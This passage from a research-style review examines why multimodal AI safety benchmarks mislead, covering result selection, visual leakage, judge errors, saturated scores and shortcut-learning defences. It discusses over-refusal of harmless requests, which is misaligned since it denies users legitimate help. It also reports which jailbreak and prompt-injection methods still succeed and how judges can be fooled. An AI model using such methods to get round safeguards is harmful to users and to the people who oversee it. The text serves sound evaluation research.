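$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{500}}\approx0.0134,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Some versions will score above 10% and others below it by luck. If their errors are independent, the lowest of 20 results lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

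$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest ASR}]\approx10\%-1.87\times1.34\%\approx7.5\%.$$

The team can now report an ASR of 7.5%, a quarter below the true rate of 10%. A version chosen before the test would score that low only about 3% of the time, so the result could easily look like a real improvement in an ordinary significance test that doesn't account for the other 19 versions. On 500 new items, the winning version's expected ASR would be 10%.

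In practice, the errors wouldn't be fully independent, because every version is tested on the same items and some items are hard for all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected lowest score would be about 8.2%. Testing on more items also reduces the effect of luck. With 2,000 independent results per version instead of 500, the expected lowest score would be about 8.7%. If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the lowest score will tend to pick a better one, but part of its lead will still be due to luck.

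Readers also see the same 7.5% if 20 teams each test just one defence honestly and only the best result gets published.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general-purpose models. Visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. Some developers could test several private versions at once without having to publish all the results. In the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking, or 43 including those on the separate ranking for vision.

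To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small vision-language model. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. A developer who published only the higher score would still have gained several places. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

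The paper also simulates the effect of testing more versions, but its figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that selection matters, although it can't show how much Meta or anyone else gained. Some of the researchers disclose that they also work for Cohere, which develops Aya and competes on the ranking.

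Private testing also gives developers more data, because each version they test receives more requests from visitors. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer could therefore climb the ranking by training a model on the kinds of requests that Arena visitors tend to make.

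Chatbot Arena doesn't rank defences, and there's no comparable audit of how many versions of a multimodal defence researchers try before publishing. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions. Researchers who publish defences could adopt a simpler form of the first recommendation by stating how many versions they tested and on which items. Readers could then discount the best result.

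### VLSBench and visual leakage

A flawed test set can also steer developers towards the wrong kind of defence. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that training a vision-language model on text alone made it safer than training it on images and text together, and took much less computation. This was surprising because much of the danger was supposed to be in the images. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced the result to a flaw in the tests called visual leakage, in which an item's text reveals the danger in its image.

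They defined the flaw with a safety judge $J$, which labels an input as safe or unsafe. An unsafe item with text $T$ and image $I$ has visual leakage if

$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe},$$

meaning that the judge reaches the same verdict without the image. For a test set of $N$ items, they then calculated two rates:

$$R_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{J(T_i,I_i)=\text{unsafe}\},$$

$$R_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{J(T_i,I_i)=J(T_i)=\text{unsafe}\}.$$

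The difference $R_1-R_2$ is the share of items that the judge classifies as unsafe only when its input includes the image. The table gives the results for four test sets, in percent, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge and GPT-4o as the second. SafeBench is the set of questions used in FigStep.

| Test set | Unsafe with image, $R_1$ | Also unsafe without it, $R_2$ | Difference | Difference with GPT-4o as judge |
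|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80 | 54.40 | 0.40 | 4.95 |
| JailBreakV, plain requests | 65.36 | 65.00 | 0.36 | 3.57 |
| HarmBench, multimodal items | 30.91 | 30.00 | 0.91 | 4.36 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 | 91.08 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

With Llama Guard as the judge, the image changed the verdict on fewer than 1% of items. This could also be because Llama Guard makes little use of images. It missed much of the harm, labelling 45% of the SafeBench items safe although their designers wrote all of them to be harmful. With GPT-4o as the judge, the image mattered in more items, but still no more than 5%. Most of the danger that either judge can detect is therefore apparent from the text alone.

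The result for SafeBench depends on which version of the items a researcher uses. The FigStep attack keeps the harmful request out of the text, but the SafeBench examples in Hu and colleagues' paper repeat the harmful words in the text, so the leakage they measured doesn't necessarily apply to the attack itself. VLSafe has the clearest problem, since both judges found that its text reveals nearly everything. It is also one of the test sets for FlowGuard, which looks for suspicious interactions between text and image. A good score on VLSafe is weak evidence of that ability. FlowGuard's results on VLSU are more relevant, because VLSU's dangerous items include ones that combine harmless-looking text and images.

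#### Building a test set without leakage

VLSBench contains 2,241 pairs of images and questions in six categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy. Hu and colleagues started with harmful questions. GPT-4o wrote some of them from a list of dangerous objects and situations, and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the rest from existing images. GPT-4o then reworded each question so that the text alone seemed harmless, and discarded those that still revealed the danger or had lost their meaning. For questions without an existing image, an image generator produced one, and Qwen2-VL checked that it showed the intended content. GPT-4o then removed pairs that were safe or didn't match, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. In one item, the picture shows drugs and syringes, while the question only mentions getting quick results from the equipment.

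The safety rate is the share of responses in which the model either refuses or answers with a suitable warning. None of the 2024 models in the main comparison did well without extra safety training. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest safety rate, at 49.8%, followed by Llama 3.2 Vision at 26.3%. GPT-4o scored 21.4%.

#### Text-only and multimodal training

Hu and colleagues then compared several kinds of safety training on the old test sets and on VLSBench. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses to the same request, and the reinforcement learning method in the table uses similar data. The table gives the safety rates, in percent, for the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

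| Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.61 | 25.32 | 6.60 |
| Text only, fine-tuning | 96.40 | 99.64 | 13.99 |
| Text only, preference training | 90.60 | 98.02 | 13.99 |
| Images and text, fine-tuning | 99.20 | 95.95 | 21.26 |
| Images and text, preference training | 96.60 | 99.91 | 27.01 |
| Images and text, reinforcement learning | 96.40 | 99.73 | 35.47 |

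A developer judging by SafeBench and VLSafe alone would have little reason to train with images, but on VLSBench, every method that used images did better than every method that used only text. The fairest comparison is between the two rows on preference training, because the text-only version used the same requests and responses with the images removed. Adding the images almost doubled the safety rate, from 14% to 27%.

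The results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, are less clear. Text-only fine-tuning raised its safety rate on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, more than four fifths of the improvement from fine-tuning with images, which raised it to 78.4%. Perhaps this model was better at applying what it had learned from text to images, or the training made it more cautious about everything. VLSBench has no harmless image-text pairs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

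Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, found a similar difference between models on FigStep with neutral text. Text-only training lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's attack success rate from 50.0% to 3.6%, but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's only from 38.8% to 30.6%. Training with images lowered both to zero. Whether a developer needs images in the training data seems to depend on the model as well as the test.

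A further complication is that GPT-4o helped to write VLSBench's items, filtered them, judged the responses and was itself tested. A danger that GPT-4o doesn't detect was unlikely to pass the filter, and if one did, GPT-4o might not mark a careless answer to it as unsafe. Its own low score at least gives no sign that it judged itself leniently. The score also suggests that recognising a danger and acting on it are separate skills, because GPT-4o had classified the pairs as unsafe when filtering them but refused or gave a warning only about a fifth of the time when answering the questions.

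### How safety scores reward over-refusal

Any change that makes a model more cautious tends to improve its score on a test set that contains only dangerous requests, even if the model is no better at recognising danger.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results show how misleading safety rates can be. On SafeBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached its highest safety rate, 99.8%, after text-only unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful responses. But the resulting model produced repetitive text on ordinary tasks and scored zero on MM-Vet. When they removed the images from 200 VLSBench items, whose text is harmless by design, Qwen2-VL's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 29.5%. The model may have refused because the picture mentioned in the question was missing, but its refusals still counted as safe. InternVL2.5 also refused more often without the images, though its overall safety rate fell.

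A short safety instruction raised LLaVA's safety rate from 6.6% to 44.5% on a sample of 500 VLSBench items. None of the training methods in the table above reached that rate, but without harmless pairs we can't tell how many unnecessary warnings the instruction would cause.

#### Separating caution from judgement

MSSBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, pairs the same harmless-looking instruction with a safe scene and a dangerous one. A question about practising a golf swing, for example, calls for help in an open field and a warning in a crowded office. The model should help in the safe scene and refuse or warn in the dangerous one. If it ignores the picture, it will behave the same way in both, so its accuracy on the two halves will add up to about 100%. Anything above that shows that the model can tell the scenes apart:

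$$D=A_{\text{safe}}+A_{\text{dangerous}}-100.$$

Here $A_{\text{safe}}$ and $A_{\text{dangerous}}$ are the accuracies in percent, and $D$ is the rate of refusals and warnings in dangerous scenes minus the rate in safe ones, in percentage points.

MOSSBench, also from 2024, measures over-refusal directly. All its requests are harmless, but each contains something a model might mistake for harmful, such as an ordinary parade that looks like a violent crowd. According to *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), the benchmark's refusal rates come from a judge model of roughly GPT-4's class.

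The table gives $D$, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.6-7B on the conversational part of MSSBench, and the model's refusal rate on MOSSBench. AdaShield-Adapt and DPP are earlier defences that add protective text to the input.

| Defence | Correct in safe scenes (%) | Correct in dangerous scenes (%) | $D$ | Refusals on MOSSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
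| AdaShield-Adapt | 85.8 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| DPP | 71.1 | 32.3 | 3.3 | 32.7 |
| SafeCoDe | 97.3 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 6.0 |

DPP would rank first on a leaderboard that included only the dangerous scenes, but almost all of its gain comes from making the model more cautious, since it gained 30 points in dangerous scenes and lost 28 in safe ones. AdaShield-Adapt gained and lost equal amounts, so it left the model no better at distinguishing safe scenes from dangerous ones. On MOSSBench, both defences made the model refuse about four times as many harmless requests.

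SafeCoDe has a clear advantage here because it gets GPT-4o's verdict on each input before the model answers. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as its own judge. The model's accuracy in dangerous scenes still rose from 12.8% to 32.7%, and its refusals on MOSSBench fell from 23.7% to 7.7%, so the outside judge can't explain the whole improvement. SafeCoDe's developers ran the comparison, though, and had an incentive to pick tests that showed its strengths.

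#### The cost of the last few successes

Ding and colleagues found the same trade-off in safety training. They trained InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless examples. Most of the training answers for the unsafe examples are simple refusals that begin with an apology. For a second version, they replaced these with answers that explain why the request is unsafe before responding safely.

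| Training of InternVL2.5-8B | FigStep ASR (%) | Correct in safe scenes (%) | Correct in dangerous scenes (%) | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| VLGuard, simple refusals | 0.0 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| VLGuard, explained answers | 0.6 | 88.3 | 35.4 | 23.8 |

The version with simple refusals ranks first on FigStep by 0.6 points, or three of the 500 questions, but it responds correctly in only 63% of safe scenes, compared with 88% for the other version. The values of $D$ are nearly equal, so the two versions distinguish safe scenes from dangerous ones about equally well and differ mainly in how cautious they are. Which one is better depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal, and the FigStep score doesn't count unnecessary refusals.

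Ding and colleagues conclude that the model trained on simple refusals can't really recognise harmful intent and tends to reject images in general. Part of their evidence is that it refused 49% of the safe instructions when they came with a blank white image. But it also refused 38% of the same instructions with no image, so much of its caution didn't depend on images. The increase in $D$ from 2.7 to 23.7 suggests that the model did learn something about danger, as well as a strong tendency to refuse.

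VLGuard training also produced the highest VLSBench safety rate in Hu and colleagues' comparison, 78.4%, with Qwen2-VL-7B. When Ding and colleagues trained the same model on VLGuard's simple refusals, it refused a third of the harmless MSSBench instructions when they were shown with their proper images. Over-refusal can't account for most of the VLSBench score, because 62.8 of the 78.4 points came from warnings rather than refusals. But a model can also warn too often, and VLSBench measures neither problem.

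### The case for shared rankings

Without shared tests, every developer could choose the attacks and the judge that suited their own defence. Shared tests also let small research groups compare their work with that of large companies. For example, *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-5-mini on safety, with almost the same helpfulness, across six multimodal benchmarks. Other researchers can check this claim on the same items or test whether it holds on different ones.

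Shared tests also help expose weak defences. Park and colleagues compared six earlier defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B under five kinds of attack. AutoSteer, which adjusts a model's internal state when a request looks dangerous, had the lowest ASR of the six (8.3%) on SPA-VL, a collection of harmful requests with images. On FigStep it had the highest, 55.0%, barely better than the undefended model's 59.3%. ASTRA ranked last on SPA-VL but second on FigStep. Park and colleagues were promoting their own method, MoRAS, and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such large reversals. Testing AutoSteer only on SPA-VL would have missed its weakness on FigStep. Public test sets also let Hu and colleagues inspect the items and discover visual leakage.

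There is also evidence that heavy use of a test set doesn't necessarily ruin its rankings. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, which researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The classifiers did worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Years of competition on the same items had evidently produced real progress, and a developer who had picked the top classifier from the old ranking would still have chosen well.

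This result is reassuring about tests of ordinary accuracy, where the new items resemble the old ones and nobody selects them to make a particular model fail. New SPA-VL requests, collected in the same way as the old ones, would probably leave AutoSteer near the top. But an attacker has no reason to collect requests in that way. If a defence $d$ has a success rate of $\text{ASR}_a(d)$ against attack $a$, a leaderboard with one test compares defences on a fixed $a$. An attacker who can choose from a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ will face the defence where it is weakest:

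$$\text{ASR}_{\text{chosen}}(d)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\text{ASR}_a(d).$$

The two measures can rank the same defences in opposite orders. ETA, which checks a response and revises it if necessary, had an ASR of 17.0% on SPA-VL, about twice AutoSteer's. Yet the most successful of the five attacks worked 17.1% of the time against ETA and 55.0% of the time against AutoSteer. Even a large new sample of SPA-VL requests wouldn't reveal this difference.

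Adding more attacks to the leaderboard reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an attacker may use one that isn't on the list. Publishing the ranking also helps attackers, who can read the papers to see which test sets the developers used and start with the kinds of input those sets leave out.

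## What a near-perfect score shows

On a saturated benchmark, where most systems score close to the limit, even large relative differences in safety can be hard to detect. Suppose one model has a true attack success rate of 0.5% and another has a rate twice as high, at 1%. If evaluators test each on 500 harmful requests, they should expect about 2.5 successful attacks on the first and 5 on the second. The standard error of the difference is about 0.55 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5-point gap between the models. The evaluators would need roughly 2,400 requests per model for the gap to reach two standard errors.

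### Why scores reach the limit

A near-perfect score can have several causes, sometimes at once, and safer models are only one possibility. The table lists the main causes and the evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The models have become safer | The ASR stays low with new requests and new attacks, and over-refusal hasn't risen |
| The items are easy or leaky | Old, weak models also do well, or models do equally well without the images |
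| The attacks have aged, meaning developers have learned to counter them | Other attacks still succeed with the same requests |
| Developers trained on similar data | Models do worse on new requests of equal difficulty |
| The judge makes more errors than the model | People who reread the flagged responses find most of them harmless |

Hu and colleagues exposed visual leakage in older test sets by removing the images. The best evidence on old attacks and training data comes from text-only tests. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 jailbreak attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for four attacks and four models.

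| Attack | Mistral-7B | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (automated search) | 91.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPTFuzzer (altered templates) | 85.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 15.5 |
| ReNeLLM (request hidden in another task) | 91.0 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 0.0 |
| ActorBreaker (several turns of conversation) | 76.0 | 53.0 | 35.5 | 73.0 |

A benchmark made up of the LLM-Adaptive and GPTFuzzer attacks would have looked saturated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but ReNeLLM succeeded against the model almost 80% of the time. An attack's age is a poor guide to whether it still works, since ReNeLLM dates from 2023 and the less effective LLM-Adaptive from 2024.

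HarmBench has been public since early 2024, and later models may have trained on it. To check, Xu and colleagues wrote new harmful requests that overlapped with it as little as possible. Under the LLM-Adaptive attack, the attack success rate (ASR) on the new requests stayed at 0% for o1-mini and was 8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their low scores didn't depend on the HarmBench requests. Qwen2.5-Max's ASR rose from zero on HarmBench to 74% on the new requests with LLM-Adaptive, and from zero to 66% with ReNeLLM. Training on HarmBench or similar data could explain the increase, but so could a filter that recognised the old requests.

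They also trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench to see how much this would help. The average attack success rate against Qwen on HarmBench fell from 56% to 36%, and the rate against Mistral on the new requests fell from 55% to 37%. One of the other two sets of results is probably a copying error, because all 13 success rates published for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for the retrained Qwen on the new requests.

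Training on the benchmark therefore seems to have helped with requests the model hadn't seen, at least under the same attacks. That is partly good news, but it makes new requests a less reliable way to detect training on similar data, so evaluators need new attacks as well. Xu and colleagues argue that training on HarmBench can't fully explain recent progress, since o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 20%, well below either retrained model. This seems right, although a large developer could have trained on far more material of the same kind.

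### Zero successes and repeated attempts

Suppose none of 500 independent attacks succeeds. If each had a chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{500}$. The largest $p$ that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx0.6\%.$$

For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

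The calculation assumes that the 500 trials are independent. If they consist of 50 requests in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the test has only 50 independent trials and the limit rises to 5.8%.

A near-perfect score is evidence only about inputs like those tested. When Wang and colleagues ran MMJailBench, the open model InternVL3-8B complied with about two of the 2,720 items that used a system role, but with 88% of those that asked for a story. An evaluator who had used only the system role could have calculated a very low upper limit on the compliance rate, but it would have been useless for predicting compliance under the other framings.

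A low success rate per attempt can also become a high one for an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt on every target has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a given target is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

At the other extreme, the attack always works on 1% of targets and never on the rest, so 100 attempts succeed no more often than one. Both cases have the same ASR for a single attempt. If the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts, the ASR over 100 attempts lies between 1% and 63%. An attacker who does learn could exceed 63%.

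In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The shortfall at 100 attempts suggests that some targets were much harder than others, or that many attempts repeated the same failed idea. Evaluators can't infer this from a single-attempt rate, so they have to measure repeated attempts directly.

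### When the judge makes most of the errors

Let $a$ be the true ASR, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate $r$ is then

$$r=ta+f(1-a).$$

If the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a true ASR of 1% becomes

$$r=0.90\times0.01+0.02\times0.99=2.88\%,$$

or about 2.9%. In a test of 500 responses, the judge would flag about 14, of which ten would be harmless. Even a perfectly safe model would have a reported ASR of 2%, so with this judge no amount of safety work could bring the expected score any lower.

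Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat a=\frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

With the numbers above, this gives $0.0088/0.88=1\%$, as it should. But when the ASR is near zero, the numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1%, the same reported score would imply a true ASR of 2.1%. If it were 3%, the corrected ASR would be −0.1%, which is impossible. The catch rate matters far less here. Lowering $t$ from 90% to 70% raises the estimate only from 1% to 1.3%.

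Evaluators also have to estimate $f$ from a sample. If they check the judge on 300 harmless responses and it flags six, their estimate is 2%. A corrected ASR of 1% would then have a standard error of about 1.2 points, which combines the uncertainty in $f$ with the sampling error from 500 test responses. The data would be compatible with a true ASR anywhere from zero to more than 3%.

Having people read every flagged response works better than the formula in this range. There are only about 14 to read, and removing the ten false alarms leaves an ASR of 0.9%. That figure still leaves out successful attacks the judge missed, so the readers should also check a sample of the responses it didn't flag.

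### How reliable the judges are

Xu and colleagues tested automated judges on 300 labelled examples by comparing the ASR calculated from each judge's verdicts with the ASR calculated from human experts' verdicts. The two differed by 11.66 points for a model asked for a yes or no, 8.33 points for Llama Guard (a model trained to classify unsafe content), and only 0.34 points for a panel of models that assess a response from several angles. But Llama Guard ran 47 times faster than the panel and used an eighteenth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

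An error of eight points would be far larger than an ASR of 1%, but the size of the error depends on the mix of responses. False alarms raise the reported ASR and misses lower it, so the two can cancel. If one sixth of responses were harmful, the judge in the worked example would produce as many misses as false alarms and report exactly the right ASR. The same judge would report a true ASR of 1% as almost 3%. A judge's error rates are therefore more informative than how closely its overall ASR matches the true one.

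The errors are also systematic. Xu and colleagues found that judges put too much weight on superficial phrases such as "sure" and misclassified harmful content placed in fiction. A judge's catch rate may therefore be lower for attacks that use stories than for plain requests, and a single correction for the whole benchmark would be wrong for both. In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main judge and Llama Guard as a check, and people resolved disagreements. This uses human time sensibly, but it misses any mistake that both judges make.

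Attackers can also write responses to mislead the judge. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that grade answers for quality, not harmfulness. They took intentionally poor answers, checked their quality by hand, and added text designed to raise their scores. In translation tests, the strongest attack raised the score by more than any change in quality could explain 94.55% of the time, counting every such rise, however small. When the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

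Li and colleagues also found that the wording of the judge's instructions and the choice of model affected how easily attacks fooled the judge. Attacks fooled JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, least often, but they moved GPT-4o's scores least on average. Models built for longer reasoning had no consistent advantage. One defence, splitting the text into different units before judging, cut the attacks' success rate to about 17% but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal usefulness.

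Harmfulness tests risk the opposite error, in which misleading text makes a harmful response look safe. A jailbreak can cause this by asking for disclaimers or an academic tone. To guard against it, Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-5, the judge in MMJailBench, not to let disclaimers, fictional framing or academic packaging hide harmful information.

Their paper also provides some of the more direct evidence on judging responses to images and text. GPT-5's harmfulness scores agreed with those of human experts at 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements count more heavily. A smaller judge trained on GPT-5's verdicts reached 0.95 against GPT-5. It is a cheaper substitute to run, but it has presumably learned GPT-5's mistakes too.

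These figures cover the whole benchmark, in which nearly half of the attacks succeeded. They are weak evidence of how accurately GPT-5 judges responses when few attacks succeed, as happened when GPT-5 was the model being tested and scored 2.17%. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless responses, false alarms would make up almost half of that score.

### Models that look safe because they see badly

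Conditional ASR, the success rate among inputs that the model understood, can rank models differently from the ordinary ASR.

Suppose evaluators show two models 500 images that contain harmful written instructions. The first model misreads the instructions in 400 images and follows them in 20 of the remaining 100. The second misreads them in 10 and follows them in 49 of the remaining 490.

| Model | ASR | Conditional ASR |
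|---|---|---|
| Poor reader | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Good reader | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The poor reader has the lower ASR but is twice as likely to comply when it understands the image. If its developer improved its vision and changed nothing else, its ASR could rise towards 20%. The ordinary ASR is more useful for people using the current version, while the conditional ASR is more useful for people building on it, although the poor reader's conditional ASR is based on only 100 images.

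Conditional ASR also depends on recognising which inputs the model misread. In MMJailBench, GPT-5 marks a mismatch when a response merely transcribes the image, repeats the prompt or makes no sense. Its labels matched the experts' 96.3% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach because only 2.26% of responses in the full benchmark were mismatches. A judge that never marked one would be right about 98% of the time. On a measure that gives mismatches and understood inputs equal weight, GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1, which implies roughly 0.7 for the mismatches alone.

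Refusals are even harder to interpret. A model that can't read an image may refuse because the picture looks suspicious, and its response can be identical to that of a model that read every word. The evaluator would then count the input as understood, and the conditional ASR would still make the model look safer than it is. One way to check whether the model can read the image is to test it separately on harmless text with the same font, size and layout. If it can't read that, its refusals of harmful text are weak evidence of good judgement.

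### What developers report

OpenAI's image-input tests from before 2026 produced scores near the maximum of 100, where higher is safer. The table gives the results that Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations* reproduces for four older models.

| Content | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5, main | GPT-5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
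| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Seventeen of the 24 scores are at least 98. The models score almost the same on the erotic-content test, and a judge with a false-alarm rate of half a percent could account for most of the gap between the three highest scores and a perfect score. The hate test still shows differences and, perhaps surprisingly, GPT-4o scores higher on it than the newer models.

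OpenAI responded to high scores on its standard tests of prohibited content by adding a harder "challenge" set. An automated judge checks responses to both sets for unsafe output and over-refusal. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also used difficult requests from real use and from people trying to break the model. It says Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Such tests are harder to saturate, but if developers pick requests that the old model got wrong, the new model will tend to look better even if the two are equally safe overall.

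A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The remark is about OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to a jailbreak test with an ASR of zero.

In a more recent example of a perfect score, Anthropic reported no successful prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If these are treated as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result also holds only with a product feature called Auto Mode switched on, so it describes the model and that feature together. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.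 This is real progress on that test, but it also shows that attacks outside the 129 scenarios could succeed.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a perfect score and a poor one in the same set of tests. Prompt injections never succeeded against a coding agent, even with 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. These are Anthropic's figures, taken second-hand from SuperAlign, a personal website, but VentureBeat likewise reports that persistent attackers got through more than half the time. The coding result alone would have misled a buyer about the agent that reads screens.

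Anthropic has also made its tests harder. One of its system cards includes separate sets of more difficult harmful and benign requests. Another covers adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. For Opus 5, Anthropic introduced new tests that use multi-turn conversations about elections. Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline responses on these tests than Opus 4.8.

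### What a saturated test is still good for

A saturated test can be very good at detecting when a model has got worse, though it is poor at detecting improvement. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 0.2% on a fixed set of 500 requests, an average of one failure per run. If a new version has no failures, that is weak evidence of improvement, because the old version would do as well 37% of the time by chance. Five or more failures would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the developer should investigate. People can read every failure when there are so few, and so catch most of the judge's false alarms. The developer should also keep running the harmless requests to detect any rise in over-refusal.

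A test can also be saturated for one model and still expose weaknesses in another. Xu and colleagues found that on the HarmBench requests, Flip, an attack that disguises a request by rearranging its text, never succeeded against o1-mini but succeeded 73.5% of the time against Qwen3-235B, a newer model. Each attack took about ten seconds in their timing test on a smaller model, so developers have little reason to leave it out of their tests, and attackers have little reason not to try it.

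## Defences that work only against known attacks

A defence can score well on a benchmark by learning to recognise the particular attacks in it. If those attacks share a template, a turn of phrase or a type of image noise, a defence that reacts to the shared feature will stop them, even if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker can then get past the defence by changing the feature and keeping the harmful aim. The defence may also block harmless inputs that have the same feature.

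He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe this mechanism for prompt injections, but it applies to other attacks as well. In their account, a defence reduces an input $o$ to some features $\phi(o)$, such as its wording, its layout or its effect on the model's internal state, and decides from those features alone:

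$$\delta(o)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{block}) & \text{if } \phi(o)\in B,\\ 0\ (\text{accept}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$B$ is the set of feature values that the defence has learned to block. The attacker searches for a rewritten input $o'$ that achieves the same goal but has features outside $B$. A static test does not include this search, so a defence that has learned the features of the test's inputs can stop nearly all of them.

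### The earlier cycle in image classification

Researchers first encountered this problem with image classifiers. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences against small pixel changes, including defences published at top conferences. They cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). The re-evaluation by Croce and Hein that produced AutoAttack fits the same pattern.

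Image defences were easier to evaluate because gradient searches over pixels take little compute and are easy to adapt. A researcher could usually break a new defence by writing some code to attack it. Searches over text are slow and need a lot of compute, and expert humans routinely do better. Researchers who test defences for language models have therefore mostly gone back to fixed lists of old prompts, or to generic searches with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade ago.

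### Safety Mirage

VLGuard, the set of safety training examples that reduced every attack's success rate to zero on two LLaVA models in MMJ-Bench, teaches models a shortcut of this kind. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of VLGuard's requests. Over 80% of the harmless requests, which the model learns to answer, begin with the same common question word. Another opening word occurs only in unsafe requests, which the model learns to refuse. Neither word has anything to do with whether a request is harmful, but a model can reduce its training errors by relying on them.

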